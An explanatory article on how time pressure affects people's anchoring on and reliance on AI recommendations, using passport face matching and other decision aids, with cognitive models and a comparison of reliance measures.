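# Time pressure and anchoring on AI recommendations

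## Deciding with an AI recommendation against the clock

Many people now see a computer's recommendation before they make a decision. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the examples of judges who consult risk assessments before sentencing, banks that use models to manage credit risk, and doctors who use software predictions from medical images. Some of this work is done quickly. Researchers who study time pressure and anchoring examine how a shortage of time changes the way people use these recommendations. The worry is that people in a hurry stay close to the system's recommendation and so correct fewer of its mistakes.

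At an automated passport gate, face recognition software compares the traveller in the booth with the photograph stored on the passport, and an operator follows the results on a screen. Suppose the screen shows "same person". This is a recommendation, which is an answer that an AI system or other decision aid proposes to the person who makes the final decision. Here, the operator decides whether to let the traveller through or stop them. The software may be wrong because the traveller is an impostor who resembles the passport's owner, and the operator can correct the error by comparing the two faces. Correction means giving the right answer when the recommendation is wrong.

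Fysh and Bindemann (2018) explain in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* that this arrangement assumes operators judge the faces independently of the software, agreeing with it when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. Operators may also have to do this while watching up to seven gates at once.

People are poor at matching faces even without software on the screen. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers comparing photographs with the people standing in front of them accepted 14% of the "fraudulent" photos. On laboratory tests the average observer errs in 10 to 30% of judgments, according to *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*. A wrong "same person" result, which the operator needs to catch, would also be rare. Fysh and Bindemann cite projections from Frontex, the European border agency,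 that gates would accept an impostor on 0.1% of trials and reject a genuine traveller on 5 to 10%, though they add that gates in real use have done worse.

### Anchors with and without information

Anchoring is the pull of a value or answer seen early on a later judgment. The idea comes from an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974. They spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 in front of participants, having rigged it to stop at 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Adjustment is the movement away from the anchor as one considers the evidence. People typically adjust too little, perhaps because adjusting takes effort and they stop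 at the first answer that looks plausible.

Rastogi and colleagues apply this idea to AI, treating the recommendation as the anchor and arguing that a person who has seen it explores fewer alternatives. But Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, points out that an AI recommendation, unlike a spin of the wheel, usually contains information. The spin is unrelated to the United Nations, so any effect it has on the estimate is a mistake. It makes sense, though, for someone bidding on a four-bedroom house to start from the sale price of the three-bedroom house next door, and for someone with good reason to think a system is right 85% of the time to give its answer a lot of weight. Collins would not call this a bias.

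Collins has a good case about the word "anchoring". In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), the simulated software was right on 92.3% of pairs and participants on their own were right on 65.3%, so nobody in that position should treat the software's answer like a random number from a wheel. But a recommendation can sway people whether or not it is reasonable to follow it, even when they are trying to resist it. In their first experiment, Fysh and Bindemann put a label reading "same", "different" or "unresolved" beside each pair of faces, warned 30 students that some labels were wrong, and told them to ignore the labels. The students still got 81% of same-person pairs right when the label was right and 72% when it was wrong. For pairs of different people, the figures were 69% and 61%.

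Collins raises a second difficulty that is harder to solve. An experimenter mostly sees only whether the person agreed with the AI. A person who agreed may have started at the recommendation and adjusted too little, or may have decided to defer unless a clear reason turned up against it. More time might affect these two mental processes differently.

### What it means to be short of time

Time pressure means having less time than one would choose to take. Experimenters create it in several ways, which do not all deprive participants of the same thing.

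A response deadline limits the total time for looking, thinking and answering. Rastogi and colleagues gave participants 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds to predict whether a student would pass a class, with the AI's prediction on the screen. Participants could not move on before the time ran out, so answering quickly did not let them finish sooner.

A short viewing time limits how much evidence people can take in. Hua and colleagues showed each pair of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and then removed it. Participants could then take as long as they liked to answer from memory. If people follow the AI more after a short view, the most likely reason is that they saw less, rather than that they had too little time to think.

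A queue of cases limits the total time but leaves people free to divide it between cases. Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Faces Against the Clock*, studied this in the laboratory without an AI. Students worked through blocks of 40 pairs of faces, with a row of person icons showing how many remained and a dial whose needle moved into a red zone when they fell behind. The target averaged between 10 and 2 seconds per pair. Students could spend longer on a hard pair and make up the time on easier ones, as a passport officer can. Accuracy fell under pressure, but the point at which it began to fall varied from 8 seconds to 2. The students also worked much faster than they had to. When the target started at 10 seconds and then tightened, the slowest student averaged 4.0 seconds per pair in the first block. A limit of 10 seconds therefore does not mean that anyone spent 10 seconds,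 and the same caution applies to experiments that include an AI. Fysh and Bindemann (2017), in *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, used similar displays with fewer pairs showing two different people, which is closer to real passport checks.

Time pressure in most workplaces probably takes the form of a queue. Hua and colleagues name queues as a next step for their work, citing earlier research in which a limit on total time did more damage than a strict limit on each case. Unlike the other arrangements, a queue lets the person decide how to divide the time among cases. An operator who sees "same person" on the screen might check that face only briefly, so the recommendation could affect how long the operator looks as well as what the operator concludes.

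### Who answers first

In an AI-first design, the recommendation is visible from the start. The passport gate uses this design, as did Fysh and Bindemann with labelled faces and Rastogi and colleagues with student predictions. In a person-first design, the person answers, sees the recommendation, and may then revise the answer. Hua and colleagues used this order.

The order matters for anchoring because a recommendation that arrives after the person has examined the faces cannot steer that examination, though it can still change the answer. It also matters for measurement, because researchers can count how often people switched only if they recorded what each person thought without help, and only a person-first design does that. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers that measured whether people followed AI advice when they should. Twenty used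 a person-first procedure and four used an AI-first one, with some using both. Researchers have good reasons to prefer person-first designs, but this means that most of the evidence comes from a procedure that the passport gate does not use.

A person-first design also divides the available time into a period before the AI's input and a period after it. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on AI in emergency medical services, summarises earlier studies as finding that people rely on the AI more when they have too little time to observe before its input, while enough time afterwards lets them evaluate the input and reduces blind adherence. This brief second-hand summary is weak evidence, but the distinction is useful because "more time" could refer to either period.

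### Reliance, overreliance and correction

Reliance means letting the recommendation determine or shift the final decision. The term is neutral, since relying on a correct recommendation is usually the best choice. Overreliance means settling on the AI's answer when it is wrong.

Studies differ on whom to count as overreliant, so they can report different amounts of overreliance from identical behaviour. Raees and Papangelis describe an older convention that counts everyone who ends up with the AI's wrong answer, and a newer one that looks only at people who had the right answer before they saw the AI's. An operator who would have mistaken the impostor for the passport's owner even without the AI is overreliant under the older convention but excluded under the newer one.

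Automation bias is a related, broader term for the tendency to accept automated output instead of searching and checking for oneself. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, stress that it can persist despite contradictory information. It can lead people to act on a wrong instruction, or to miss a problem because the system raised no alarm. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, it affects both experts and novices, and training or instructions cannot prevent it.

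For a question with two possible answers, such as "same person or different people?", everything that can happen fits into four cells.

| | Person follows the AI | Person overrules the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Right decision | Wrong decision; good advice lost |
| **AI is wrong** | Wrong decision; overreliance | Right decision; correction |

(Where there are more than two answers, a person can overrule a wrong recommendation and still be wrong, so overruling and correcting come apart.)

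More reliance moves cases from the right-hand column to the left, which turns wrong decisions into right ones in the top row and does the reverse in the bottom row. As an invented example, suppose an operator sees 100 cases, the AI is right in 90 of them, and the operator follows it 80% of the time in both rows. The operator gets 72 of the 90 right and corrects 2 of the 10 errors, for a total of 74 correct decisions. If haste raises the rate of following to 90% in both rows, the total becomes 81 plus 1, or 82. Overall accuracy rises by eight percentage points, but the operator corrects half as many of the AI's errors. If the AI had been right in only 50 of the 100 cases, the total would have been 50 at both rates.

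Rastogi and colleagues set out the same split algebraically and conclude that anchoring is beneficial when the AI is right. A human checker contributes by following the AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong, which is the gap between the two rows. The operator in the example has no such gap, so their decisions to overrule the software are no better than random.

People do somewhat better than random guessing, but wrong labels still mislead them. In their second experiment, Fysh and Bindemann told another 30 students that most labels were right and some wrong, and asked them to check each pair carefully. On pairs showing two different people, the students answered correctly 70% of the time when the label read "different", 69% when it read "unresolved" and 48% when it wrongly read "same". Compared with "unresolved", the right label raised accuracy by only one point, while the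 wrong one lowered it by 21. On pairs showing one person, the right label helped more and the wrong one did less harm: accuracy was 85% with the right label, 74% with "unresolved" and 66% with the wrong one. The 48% comes from few judgments, since each student saw only three impostor pairs with a wrong label, but accepting an impostor is the error border officers most want to avoid.

Fysh and Bindemann's results show that a recommendation influences decisions, but they did not vary the time available. It therefore remains open whether less time increases reliance on the recommendation, whether it reduces correction, and, if so, whether added time restores correction.

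How much people rely on an AI recommendation does not show how well they correct its errors. When Hua and colleagues cut viewing time from 10 seconds to 2, participants relied more on the software, changing their answer after seeing its answer on 17.7% of pairs instead of 14.8%. They did not accept significantly more of its errors, but the software made only two errors in each time condition, too few to show that participants corrected errors as well with less time.

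Extra time may help people reject wrong recommendations, but it may also lead them to reject correct ones, so a fair test of added time has to count both cases in the table. In a queue, extra time spent on one traveller is usually taken from the next.

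## Why less time could mean more agreement with the AI

Someone with 10 seconds to judge a case might agree with the AI more often than someone with 25 seconds for several reasons. They might start from the AI's answer and stop adjusting it too soon. They might not have seen enough evidence to outweigh it. Or the AI's answer might give one response a head start that their own evidence has no time to overcome. Psychologists have developed each of these explanations in some detail, and they predict different effects of extra time.

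### Adjusting in steps and stopping early

Americans who have to estimate the boiling point of water on Mount Everest often start from 212°F, the figure they know, and adjust down because the air is thinner. Epley and Gilovich (2006), in *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, studied why such adjustments are usually too small. They concluded that people stop once they reach a value that seems plausible, unless they are able and willing to search for a better one. People enter the range of plausible values from the anchor's side, so they tend to stop short of their best estimate. Someone in a hurry is less able to keep searching.

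Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, argue that it can be sensible to stop adjusting an estimate early. In their model, a person repeatedly considers small changes to the current estimate and is more likely to accept changes that make it more probable. After enough steps, the starting point no longer matters. But every step takes time, and later steps remove less error than earlier ones. The best plan is to stop when the improvement from another step isn't worth the time, which usually leaves the estimate biased towards the anchor.

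A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose the AI gives a figure that is a distance d from the one the person would reach with unlimited thought. Each step of adjustment leaves a fraction r of the remaining distance and costs c, measured in the same units as the error. After n steps the total cost is

d·r^n + c·n

The first term is the remaining error and the second is the penalty for the time spent. Their sum is smallest when the remaining error equals c/ln(1/r). If r is 0.8 and the person starts 40 units away, they take about ten steps and stop about 4.5 units short when c is 1. When c is 3, they take about five steps and stop about 13.4 units short.

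If the AI's error is small, adjusting its figure may not be worthwhile. When c is 3 and the AI is off by 10 units, the first step would remove only 2 units of error, which is less than c, so the person keeps the AI's figure. A person in a hurry would therefore reduce the AI's large errors and leave its small ones alone.

Time pressure can enter this calculation in two ways. A queue raises c, because time spent on one case leaves less for the others. A deadline limits n. A person who starts 40 units away and has time for only three steps ends about 20 units short. If their c is 1, extending the deadline helps only until it allows ten steps, because they would stop then anyway. Extra time only helps people who were using all the time they had, and the students in Bindemann and colleagues' study didn't use all of the 10 seconds they were given for each pair of faces.

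The same group tested the effect of penalizing slow answers in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (2018). Online participants predicted when a fictional commuter would board a bus, using the timetable, the commuter's arrival time and ten past departures. They had no deadline, but in some rounds they lost 30 of a possible 100 points for each second they took. In the first experiment, 24 participants started from their own guesses. Their estimates covered 50.7% of the distance from the starting point to the actual departure time without the penalty, and 31.0% with it. In the second, 43 participants first said whether the commuter would leave before or after a time chosen by the experimenters. Their estimates covered 37.2% of the distance without the penalty and 28.2% with it. Departures were partly random, so even a perfect forecaster would not have covered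 the whole distance, but the two conditions can still be compared.

The stepwise account may not apply to AI recommendations, because they come from an outside source. In *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004), Epley and Gilovich argued that people adjust from anchors they produce themselves and know to be close but wrong. Their evidence suggested that people do not adjust at all from uncertain anchors that come from an outside source. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson replied in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment* (2010) that people do adjust from anchors that others provide, but that this is harder to detect when they are unsure which direction to adjust. When there are only two possible answers, people can adjust in only one direction, so AI recommendations of this kind should at least avoid that problem.

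More recent evidence is less favourable. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) reports four preregistered studies with 898 participants in total, none of which found that time limits strengthened anchoring. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a hint that was about half or double the true figure. The group with a time limit took a median of 124 seconds, and the other group took 266. The gap between estimates after high and low hints was 1,629 km in the group with a time limit and 1,507 km in the other, a difference small enough to be chance.

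Another of their studies is closer to AI advice, because the anchor was an example answer from "another participant". In that study, 368 people answered general knowledge questions, and some people had a limit of seven seconds. The hurried group took 4.2 seconds on average and the others took 9.9. The example answers strongly influenced both groups, but the researchers found no sign that they influenced the hurried group more.

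Some of the older evidence has also weakened. Röseler, Bögler and colleagues repeated three of the experiments behind Epley and Gilovich's account with 657 participants (*Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, 2024). Anchoring appeared reliably, but it was no stronger when people had something else to keep in mind, and warning them about it did not reduce the effect. FORRT's record of replications lists this as a mixed result for Epley and Gilovich's 2006 paper, along with one failed replication.

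These results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that haste strengthens anchors. They may be less relevant to AI advice, though, because most of the questions tested general knowledge. Someone who does not know the length of the Volga after four seconds probably will not know it after twenty, whereas an operator comparing two faces can notice something new each second. The bus experiment also rewarded accuracy, while Röseler and colleagues' studies did not. Extra time may help mainly when people can use it to find new evidence.

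### Weighing the AI's answer against one's own evidence

Rastogi and colleagues provide a formula in which evidence has this role. They describe a person who combines what they see in the case, what the AI recommends and what they believed beforehand. When there are two possible answers, each of these can be written as odds in favour of the AI's answer. An ideal reasoner multiplies the three together, assuming that the AI's output and the person's own evidence are independent of each other once the true answer is given. To allow for bias, the researchers raise each to a power:

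final odds = (own evidence)^α × (AI's recommendation)^β × (prior belief)^γ

The person agrees with the AI if the final odds are above 1. When all three exponents equal 1, the person gives everything its proper weight. A β above 1 represents anchoring, which gives too much weight to the AI's answer. A γ above 1 represents confirmation bias, which gives too much weight to what the person already believed.

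Suppose a person has no prior leaning and hears that the AI is right 85% of the time. Its recommendation then gives odds of 0.85 to 0.15, or 5.67 to 1, in favour of its answer. In this invented example, the person's own evidence after 10 seconds favours the other answer by 3 to 1. Dividing 5.67 by 3 leaves odds of 1.9 to 1 for the AI's answer, so they agree with it. After 25 seconds they have seen more, and their evidence favours the other answer by 8 to 1. The odds are now 1.4 to 1 against the AI's answer, so they overrule it.

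This person had a β of 1 throughout. They agreed under the short deadline because they had less evidence to weigh against the recommendation. The table compares them with two people who see the same evidence, one of whom gives the AI too little weight and the other too much.

| Weight on the AI (β) | Contrary evidence needed to overrule it | After 10 seconds (3 to 1) | After 25 seconds (8 to 1) |
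|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4 to 1 | Overrules | Overrules |
| 1 | 5.7 to 1 | Agrees | Overrules |
| 1.5 | 13.5 to 1 | Agrees | Agrees |

With these numbers, only the unbiased person's answer depends on the time available. Other numbers would give other patterns, but time can affect agreement even without bias.

This is a problem for using agreement to measure anchoring, as Rastogi and colleagues do. They reason that agreement becomes more likely as β rises, and certain as β grows without limit. They add that the measure needs cases in which the person has reason to choose a different answer. This is true, but agreement also becomes more likely when the person's own evidence is weaker, and a short deadline weakens it. Their participants disagreed more often with wrong predictions about students when given more time, but the cause could have been either a lower β or more evidence.

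The formula also implies that a short deadline can make checking pointless. Suppose the evidence a person could find against the AI in 10 seconds is at most 5 to 1. An unbiased person will then agree with the AI whatever they see, so they have no reason to look. To a supervisor, this would look like complacency. A longer deadline makes looking worthwhile if the person could find evidence stronger than the 5.67 to 1 odds in the AI's favor. If the AI were right 95% of the time, those odds would be 19 to 1, and even the evidence from 25 seconds would not be enough to outweigh them.

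On this account, extra time should help most when people have the skill to use it and the case contains more to find. It should mainly change how they respond to wrong recommendations, since further evidence will usually confirm the right ones. If people see the same material and only their time to answer varies, agreement should hardly change. Haste might also raise β, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

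The formula can describe people who give too much weight to useful advice, but not the pull of a number they know to be irrelevant. The proper odds for a spin of Tversky and Kahneman's wheel are 1 to 1, and 1 raised to any power is still 1. The formula therefore predicts that the wheel will have no effect, however large β is.

### Evidence that builds up over time

Rastogi and colleagues' formula does not include time, but the timing of a decision is central to another family of psychological models, called evidence accumulation models. In these models, evidence for each possible answer builds up as a person looks at a case, and they give whichever answer reaches a threshold first. Someone in a hurry may settle for a lower threshold, or give the answer that is ahead when time runs out.

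Suppose an impostor is at a passport gate, and each second the operator looks adds 1 point to "different" and half a point to "same". The software's answer, "same person", gives "same" a head start of 4 points, which keeps it ahead until the eighth second. An operator who answers after 10 seconds stops the impostor, 10 points to 9, but one who has to answer after 6 seconds lets the impostor through, 7 to 6. Without the software, the second operator would have been right, 6 to 3.

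The head start may be entirely reasonable. In this kind of model it can represent a prior belief, and it makes sense to expect software that is usually right to be right again. The race model is therefore partly another way of describing how people weigh evidence, but it also makes a prediction about response times. When the AI is wrong, evidence for the correct answer has to overcome the head start before a person chooses it, so corrections should be slow.

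In *Automated decision aids* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2022), participants in a simulated air traffic control task judged whether aircraft were in conflict, either alone or with an aid that was right 75% or 95% of the time. Compared with working alone, they were more accurate when the aid was right and made more errors when it was wrong. When they gave the right answer despite wrong advice, they took longer than on matched decisions without an aid. A deadline would probably prevent some of these corrections, since they need the extra time. The study did not test this prediction, because it compared levels of reliability, not different deadlines.

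The researchers then fitted an accumulation model to the choices and response times to work out how the advice affected participants' decisions. A person can use an aid as an advisor, so that the advice influences how they process the evidence about the aircraft but that evidence still drives the response. Or they can accumulate evidence directly from the advice, which lets it trigger a response more or less on its own. Strickland and colleagues found that participants mostly treated the 75% aid as an advisor, but accumulated evidence directly from the advice of the 95% aid. People who trusted the aid more also accumulated more evidence directly from its advice.

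Extra time should help someone who uses the AI as an advisor, because they have longer to accumulate their own evidence. It may do little for someone who responds to the advice directly, who may answer before their own evidence has much influence and leave an extra 15 seconds unused. The software in Hua and colleagues' face matching experiment was closer in accuracy to the 95% aid than to the 75% one. If the pattern holds outside air traffic control, extra time could help least with the most reliable systems.

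A related experiment on the same kind of task suggests another way haste could matter. *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse* fitted a model to data from 24 people who each made 2,400 decisions, some of them with an aid that was right 90% of the time. The paper credits inhibitory control, the capacity to hold back a response, with letting people benefit from the advice while limiting the harm it does when wrong. If hurrying makes it harder to hold back, people could follow more wrong advice even with the same evidence in front of them. So many decisions per person help in fitting a model, but people new to a system may behave differently than these practiced participants.

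### Whether following the AI is a bias

Collins has the unbiased person in the table in mind when he objects to the word "bias". He treats the AI's stated accuracy as a strong prior. If one of his children told him a coin was normal and then flipped two heads, he would barely change his mind about the coin.

Collins also objects to the test of bias. Rastogi and colleagues compared people who saw the AI's answer with people who did not. The first group was less accurate when the AI was wrong, and the researchers took this as a sign of anchoring bias. But to avoid any loss of accuracy in those cases, people would have had to ignore the AI completely. That would have been unreasonable, because the experimenters had deliberately told them the AI was more accurate than it was.

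He thinks the more common problem is "insufficient anchoring". He cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with an AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone, except on creative tasks. He also reanalysed data from an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people could alter a statistical model's forecasts. In one group the alterations made no difference to the average error, and in another they increased it. People like this have a β below 1. The person in the top row of the table overrules the AI after 10 seconds on evidence of only 3 to 1. A deadline that left them with less evidence might make them more accurate.

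Collins is right that agreeing with a wrong recommendation does not prove bias. But researchers can model what people should have concluded from the information they had and check whether people fall short of that, and he accepts that people could be biased by this standard.

An older experiment, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, shows how people might fail to weigh an aid's advice properly against the evidence. On the six events where the aid was wrong, people working without it responded correctly 97% of the time, so the evidence must have been easy to read. That accuracy corresponds to odds of about 32 to 1, compared with about 7 to 1 for an aid that is right 88% of the time. Someone who had looked at the evidence and weighed both properly should usually have overruled the aid. Yet people with the aid were 88.67% accurate across all events, almost exactly as accurate as the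 aid itself, as one would expect if they mostly followed it. People without the aid did worse overall, at 83.68%, so relying on it was worthwhile on average, but it probably also led people to make errors they could easily have caught.

A defender of Collins could answer that these people may not have looked at the evidence. Not looking can be sensible if looking takes time and the aid is usually right. Lieder and colleagues defend anchoring on similar grounds, suggesting that it may not be a cognitive bias if leaning towards the anchor is part of using time well.

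The difficulty with this defence is that the person who saves the time may not be the one who suffers from the error. In the first bus experiment, participants covered 57.8% of the distance when they lost points for errors but not for time, and only 19.6% when they lost points for time but not for errors. A passport operator whose supervisor complains about long queues but never finds out about missed impostors is in much the same position as the second group. Following the software might be a reasonable choice for the operator and still be a bad result for the border agency. The problem is that the job penalises delays more than errors, rather than that the operator is biased.

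### Telling bias from reasonable deference

The most direct test would keep the evidence the same and change only the time people have to answer. If a shorter deadline still increased agreement, seeing less evidence could not explain it. A study by Röseler and colleagues used this design with hints instead of AI advice. Sixty participants saw a grid of the letters "b" and "d" for two seconds, then chose between two possible counts of the letter "b". They had either one second to answer or as long as they liked. The hints had no reliable effect on their choices, with or without the time limit. However, the researchers had planned for 100 participants, and the averages leaned in the direction they had predicted. A hint such as "There are more than 15" is also much weaker than a recommendation to choose one of the options. The same experiment with a credible AI recommendation would be more informative.

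Researchers could also measure how much evidence people have. If people working alone are right 75% of the time after 10 seconds, their evidence gives them odds of about 3 to 1 on average. If they are right 89% of the time after 25 seconds, the odds are about 8 to 1. Comparing these odds with how accurate people believe the AI is would show how often they ought to follow it, and agreement above that level would point to a β above 1. Averages are not quite enough, because a person may be almost certain about one case and guessing on the next. Researchers would need each person's confidence in each case before the advice appears, or a good estimate of it from people who worked without the AI.

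Another test is to change what people know about the AI's accuracy. Reasonable deference should grow with the AI's reliability. On a question with two equally likely answers, it should disappear if people know the AI is right only half the time, because the recommendation then contains no useful information. Any remaining influence would be anchoring in Tversky and Kahneman's original sense. Strickland and colleagues' participants relied less on the 75% aid than on the 95% one, so they were responding to reliability, but this does not show whether they gave either aid the right amount of weight.

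Finally, it would help to record what people look at before they answer. An operator who notices that the faces differ and still accepts "same person" has probably given the software too much weight. More time is less likely to help that operator than one who never compared the faces. The second operator decided, wisely or not, how to spend their time, and extra seconds could help if they used them to look.

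## How reliance is measured when time pressure also lowers skill

When a passport operator lets an impostor through after the software has shown "same person", the software may have swayed the operator, or the operator may have thought the faces matched anyway. A short deadline can make both more likely. To find out whether time pressure increases a recommendation's influence, researchers have to separate that influence from the loss of skill that comes with hurrying, and several common measures of reliance mix the two.

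### Measures for choices

The simplest measure is agreement:

agreement = final answers that match the AI's ÷ all cases

Researchers can calculate agreement with the AI in any design, because it needs only the person's final answer and the AI's. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, a 2026 study of students consulting ChatGPT, uses it as a general measure of reliance. But agreement does not distinguish people who follow the AI from people whose own judgment happens to match it, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*.

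Researchers who study overreliance often look only at the AI's errors:

agreement with wrong advice = final answers that match the AI's ÷ all answers, counting only cases where the AI is wrong

With two possible answers, a rate of 60% means people corrected the other 40% of the errors. The ChatGPT study uses this rate as its main sign of harmful reliance and, following the older convention, also counts people who were already wrong before they saw the advice.

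Researchers who record a first answer can calculate how often people switch:

switch rate = first answers changed to the AI's ÷ first answers that differed from the AI's

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance in almost the same way, as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own. They leave out cases where the two agree, because those cases don't show whether the person relied on the AI. Hua and colleagues' switching figures are shares of all pairs of faces, not just those where the person and the software disagreed. The figures could therefore differ between time limits because people switched more readily or because they disagreed with the software more often to begin with.

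A switch can be an improvement or a mistake. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore proposed two measures:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ wrong first answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept after wrong advice ÷ right first answers that met wrong advice

Someone who took all the good advice they needed and resisted all the bad advice would score 1 on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) shows why both measures are needed. In its experiment, 46 people decided from a list of symptoms whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, and could then revise their answers after seeing a screening tool's diagnosis. With a tool trained on equal numbers of each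 disease, relative AI reliance averaged 0.55 and relative self-reliance 0.58. With a tool trained mostly on dengue cases, the figures were 0.12 and 0.75. People resisted more of the second tool's errors, but they also rejected most of its correct advice when their own answer was wrong.

A right first answer that wrong advice overturns is called a negative consultation. The most informative rate is the complement of relative self-reliance:

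overturn rate = right first answers changed to wrong after wrong advice ÷ right first answers that met wrong advice

Other researchers divide the same count by different totals. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, a study of pathologists, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) divided it by all AI-assisted assessments, including those where the AI was right and could not have caused such an error. Raees and Papangelis's formula for overreliance divides it by all initial disagreements.

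The studies in their review measured reliance in different ways. Of 22 studies, 13 reported overreliance, nine relative self-reliance and eight a switch rate. Researchers also label the same behavior differently. When a person gives up a wrong answer for the AI's right one, Schemmer and colleagues call this correct AI reliance, while another scheme described in the review uses the term "beneficial over-reliance".

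### Measures for estimates and longer tasks

When the answer is a number, a person can move part of the way towards the AI. The usual measure is weight of advice:

weight of advice = (F − I) / (A − I)

Here I is the first estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. Someone who starts at 40, sees an AI estimate of 60 and settles on 50 has a weight of advice of 0.5. A score of 0 means the advice changed nothing, and 1 means the person adopted it completely. The score is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and it can be extreme when the two are close. Someone who starts at 40, sees 41 and settles on 43 scores 3. Researchers often clip such scores to between 0 and 1, but Rosbach and colleagues warn that this can hide the true size of the effect.

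They use a normalised version instead, based on absolute distances:

normalised weight = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

One measure of reliance divides the change in a person's estimate by the sum of that change and the distance between their final estimate and the AI's advice. The score always falls between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show the direction of the change. With a first estimate of 40 and advice of 60, a person who moves up to 45 scores 0.25, and so does a person who moves away from the advice to 30. If the AI agreed with the first estimate, any change scores 0.5.

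These scores can rise under time pressure just because people become less consistent. Suppose people ignore the AI's recommendation of 60 and estimate again, with half of them answering 5 above their first estimate of 40 and half answering 5 below. Their normalised weights average 0.21. If a deadline makes their second estimates differ by 10 instead of 5, the average rises to 0.38, although they still ignore the AI. The ordinary weight of advice averages zero in both cases. The problem is greatest when the two estimates are far apart in time, and the pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study made theirs two weeks apart.

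A real increase in the weight of advice may also be sensible. If a person and an AI are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best weight is 0.5. More generally, and assuming neither tends to guess too high or too low, it is

best weight on the AI = person's average squared error ÷ (person's average squared error + AI's average squared error)

If a deadline doubles the person's squared error and leaves the AI's unchanged, the best weight to give the AI's advice rises from 0.5 to 0.67. People usually give advice less weight than they should. Rosbach and colleagues cite an average weight of about 0.3 for advice in general, and 0.54 for general practitioners using an AI to assess cancer risk. A hurried person who raises the weight from 0.3 to 0.4 may be further from the best weight than before.

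None of these measures suits someone who works with a chatbot for an hour and adopts parts of many replies, a difficulty Ibrahim and colleagues discuss at length. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, try to measure how much work the AI saved. They record the n steps a person took, replace each AI-assisted step with the steps an average person would have needed without the AI, and count the new total, m:

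offloading score = (m − n) / m

One study scored developers by the share of steps they saved, so someone who took 12 steps on a job that would otherwise take 20 scored 0.4. The 40 freelance developers had either one hour or four hours to build a web application with AI tools. The score averaged 0.451 with one hour and 0.308 with four. Developers with one hour also kept a higher share of the AI-written code, 0.152 against 0.052, but with so few developers this difference could be due to chance.

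This experiment was meant to validate the score. The researchers assumed that time pressure increases reliance and took the higher scores as a sign that their measure works, so using the same result as the main evidence for that assumption would be circular. The comparison is also incomplete, because a developer with one hour and no AI might have skipped steps that the imagined average person takes. The number of steps saved does not show whether developers caught the AI's errors.

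### A deadline that only lowers skill

A deadline can increase overreliance without making the AI's advice more persuasive. In an invented example, the AI is wrong on 20 cases in a yes-or-no task, and people switch to its answer in half of their disagreements with it, whether or not they have a time limit.

Without a time limit, people start with the right answer on 16 of the 20 cases where the advice is wrong. They switch to the wrong answer on 8 of these and were already wrong on 4, so they end up wrong on 12. With a limit, they start right on only 12 cases. They switch on 6 and were already wrong on 8, so they end up wrong on 14. Agreement with wrong advice rises from 60% to 70%, and correction falls from 40% to 30%. But the number of switches falls from 8 to 6, and the switch rate stays at 50% of initially right answers. All the extra errors come from cases that people got wrong before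 they saw the advice.

The measures differ even more once they include cases where the AI is right. Suppose there are 80 such cases. As in the other cases, people's initial answers are right 80% of the time without a time limit and 60% of the time with one. Again, people switch to the AI's answer in half of the cases where they disagree with it, and they never change an answer that matches the AI's.

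| Measure | No limit | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, all 100 cases | 84% | 78% |
| Agreement when the AI is wrong | 60% | 70% |
| Correction when the AI is wrong | 40% | 30% |
| Switches ÷ disagreements | 50% | 50% |
| Switches ÷ all cases | 16% | 22% |
| Overturned answers ÷ right first answers that met wrong advice | 50% | 50% |
| Overturned answers ÷ all disagreements | 25% | 14% |
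| Overturned answers ÷ all cases | 8% | 6% |

Three researchers could observe the same behaviour and disagree about whether time pressure increased reliance, reduced it or made no difference.

The lost corrections are harmful whatever their cause, and a border agency should care about them, but the remedy depends on the cause. If operators can't tell two faces apart in the time they have, making the recommendation less prominent won't help them do it.

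Researchers can work back from the final errors to the pull of the advice if they know how well people do without it. Let e be the share of AI-wrong cases that people get wrong unaided, and s the share of their right answers that wrong advice overturns. Then

errors with wrong advice = e + (1 − e) × s

and therefore

s = (errors with wrong advice − e) / (1 − e)

In the example, s is 0.5 both without a time limit, (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8, and with one, (0.7 − 0.4) / 0.6. If the deadline had also strengthened the pull, raising s to 0.75, people would have ended up wrong on 85% of these cases.

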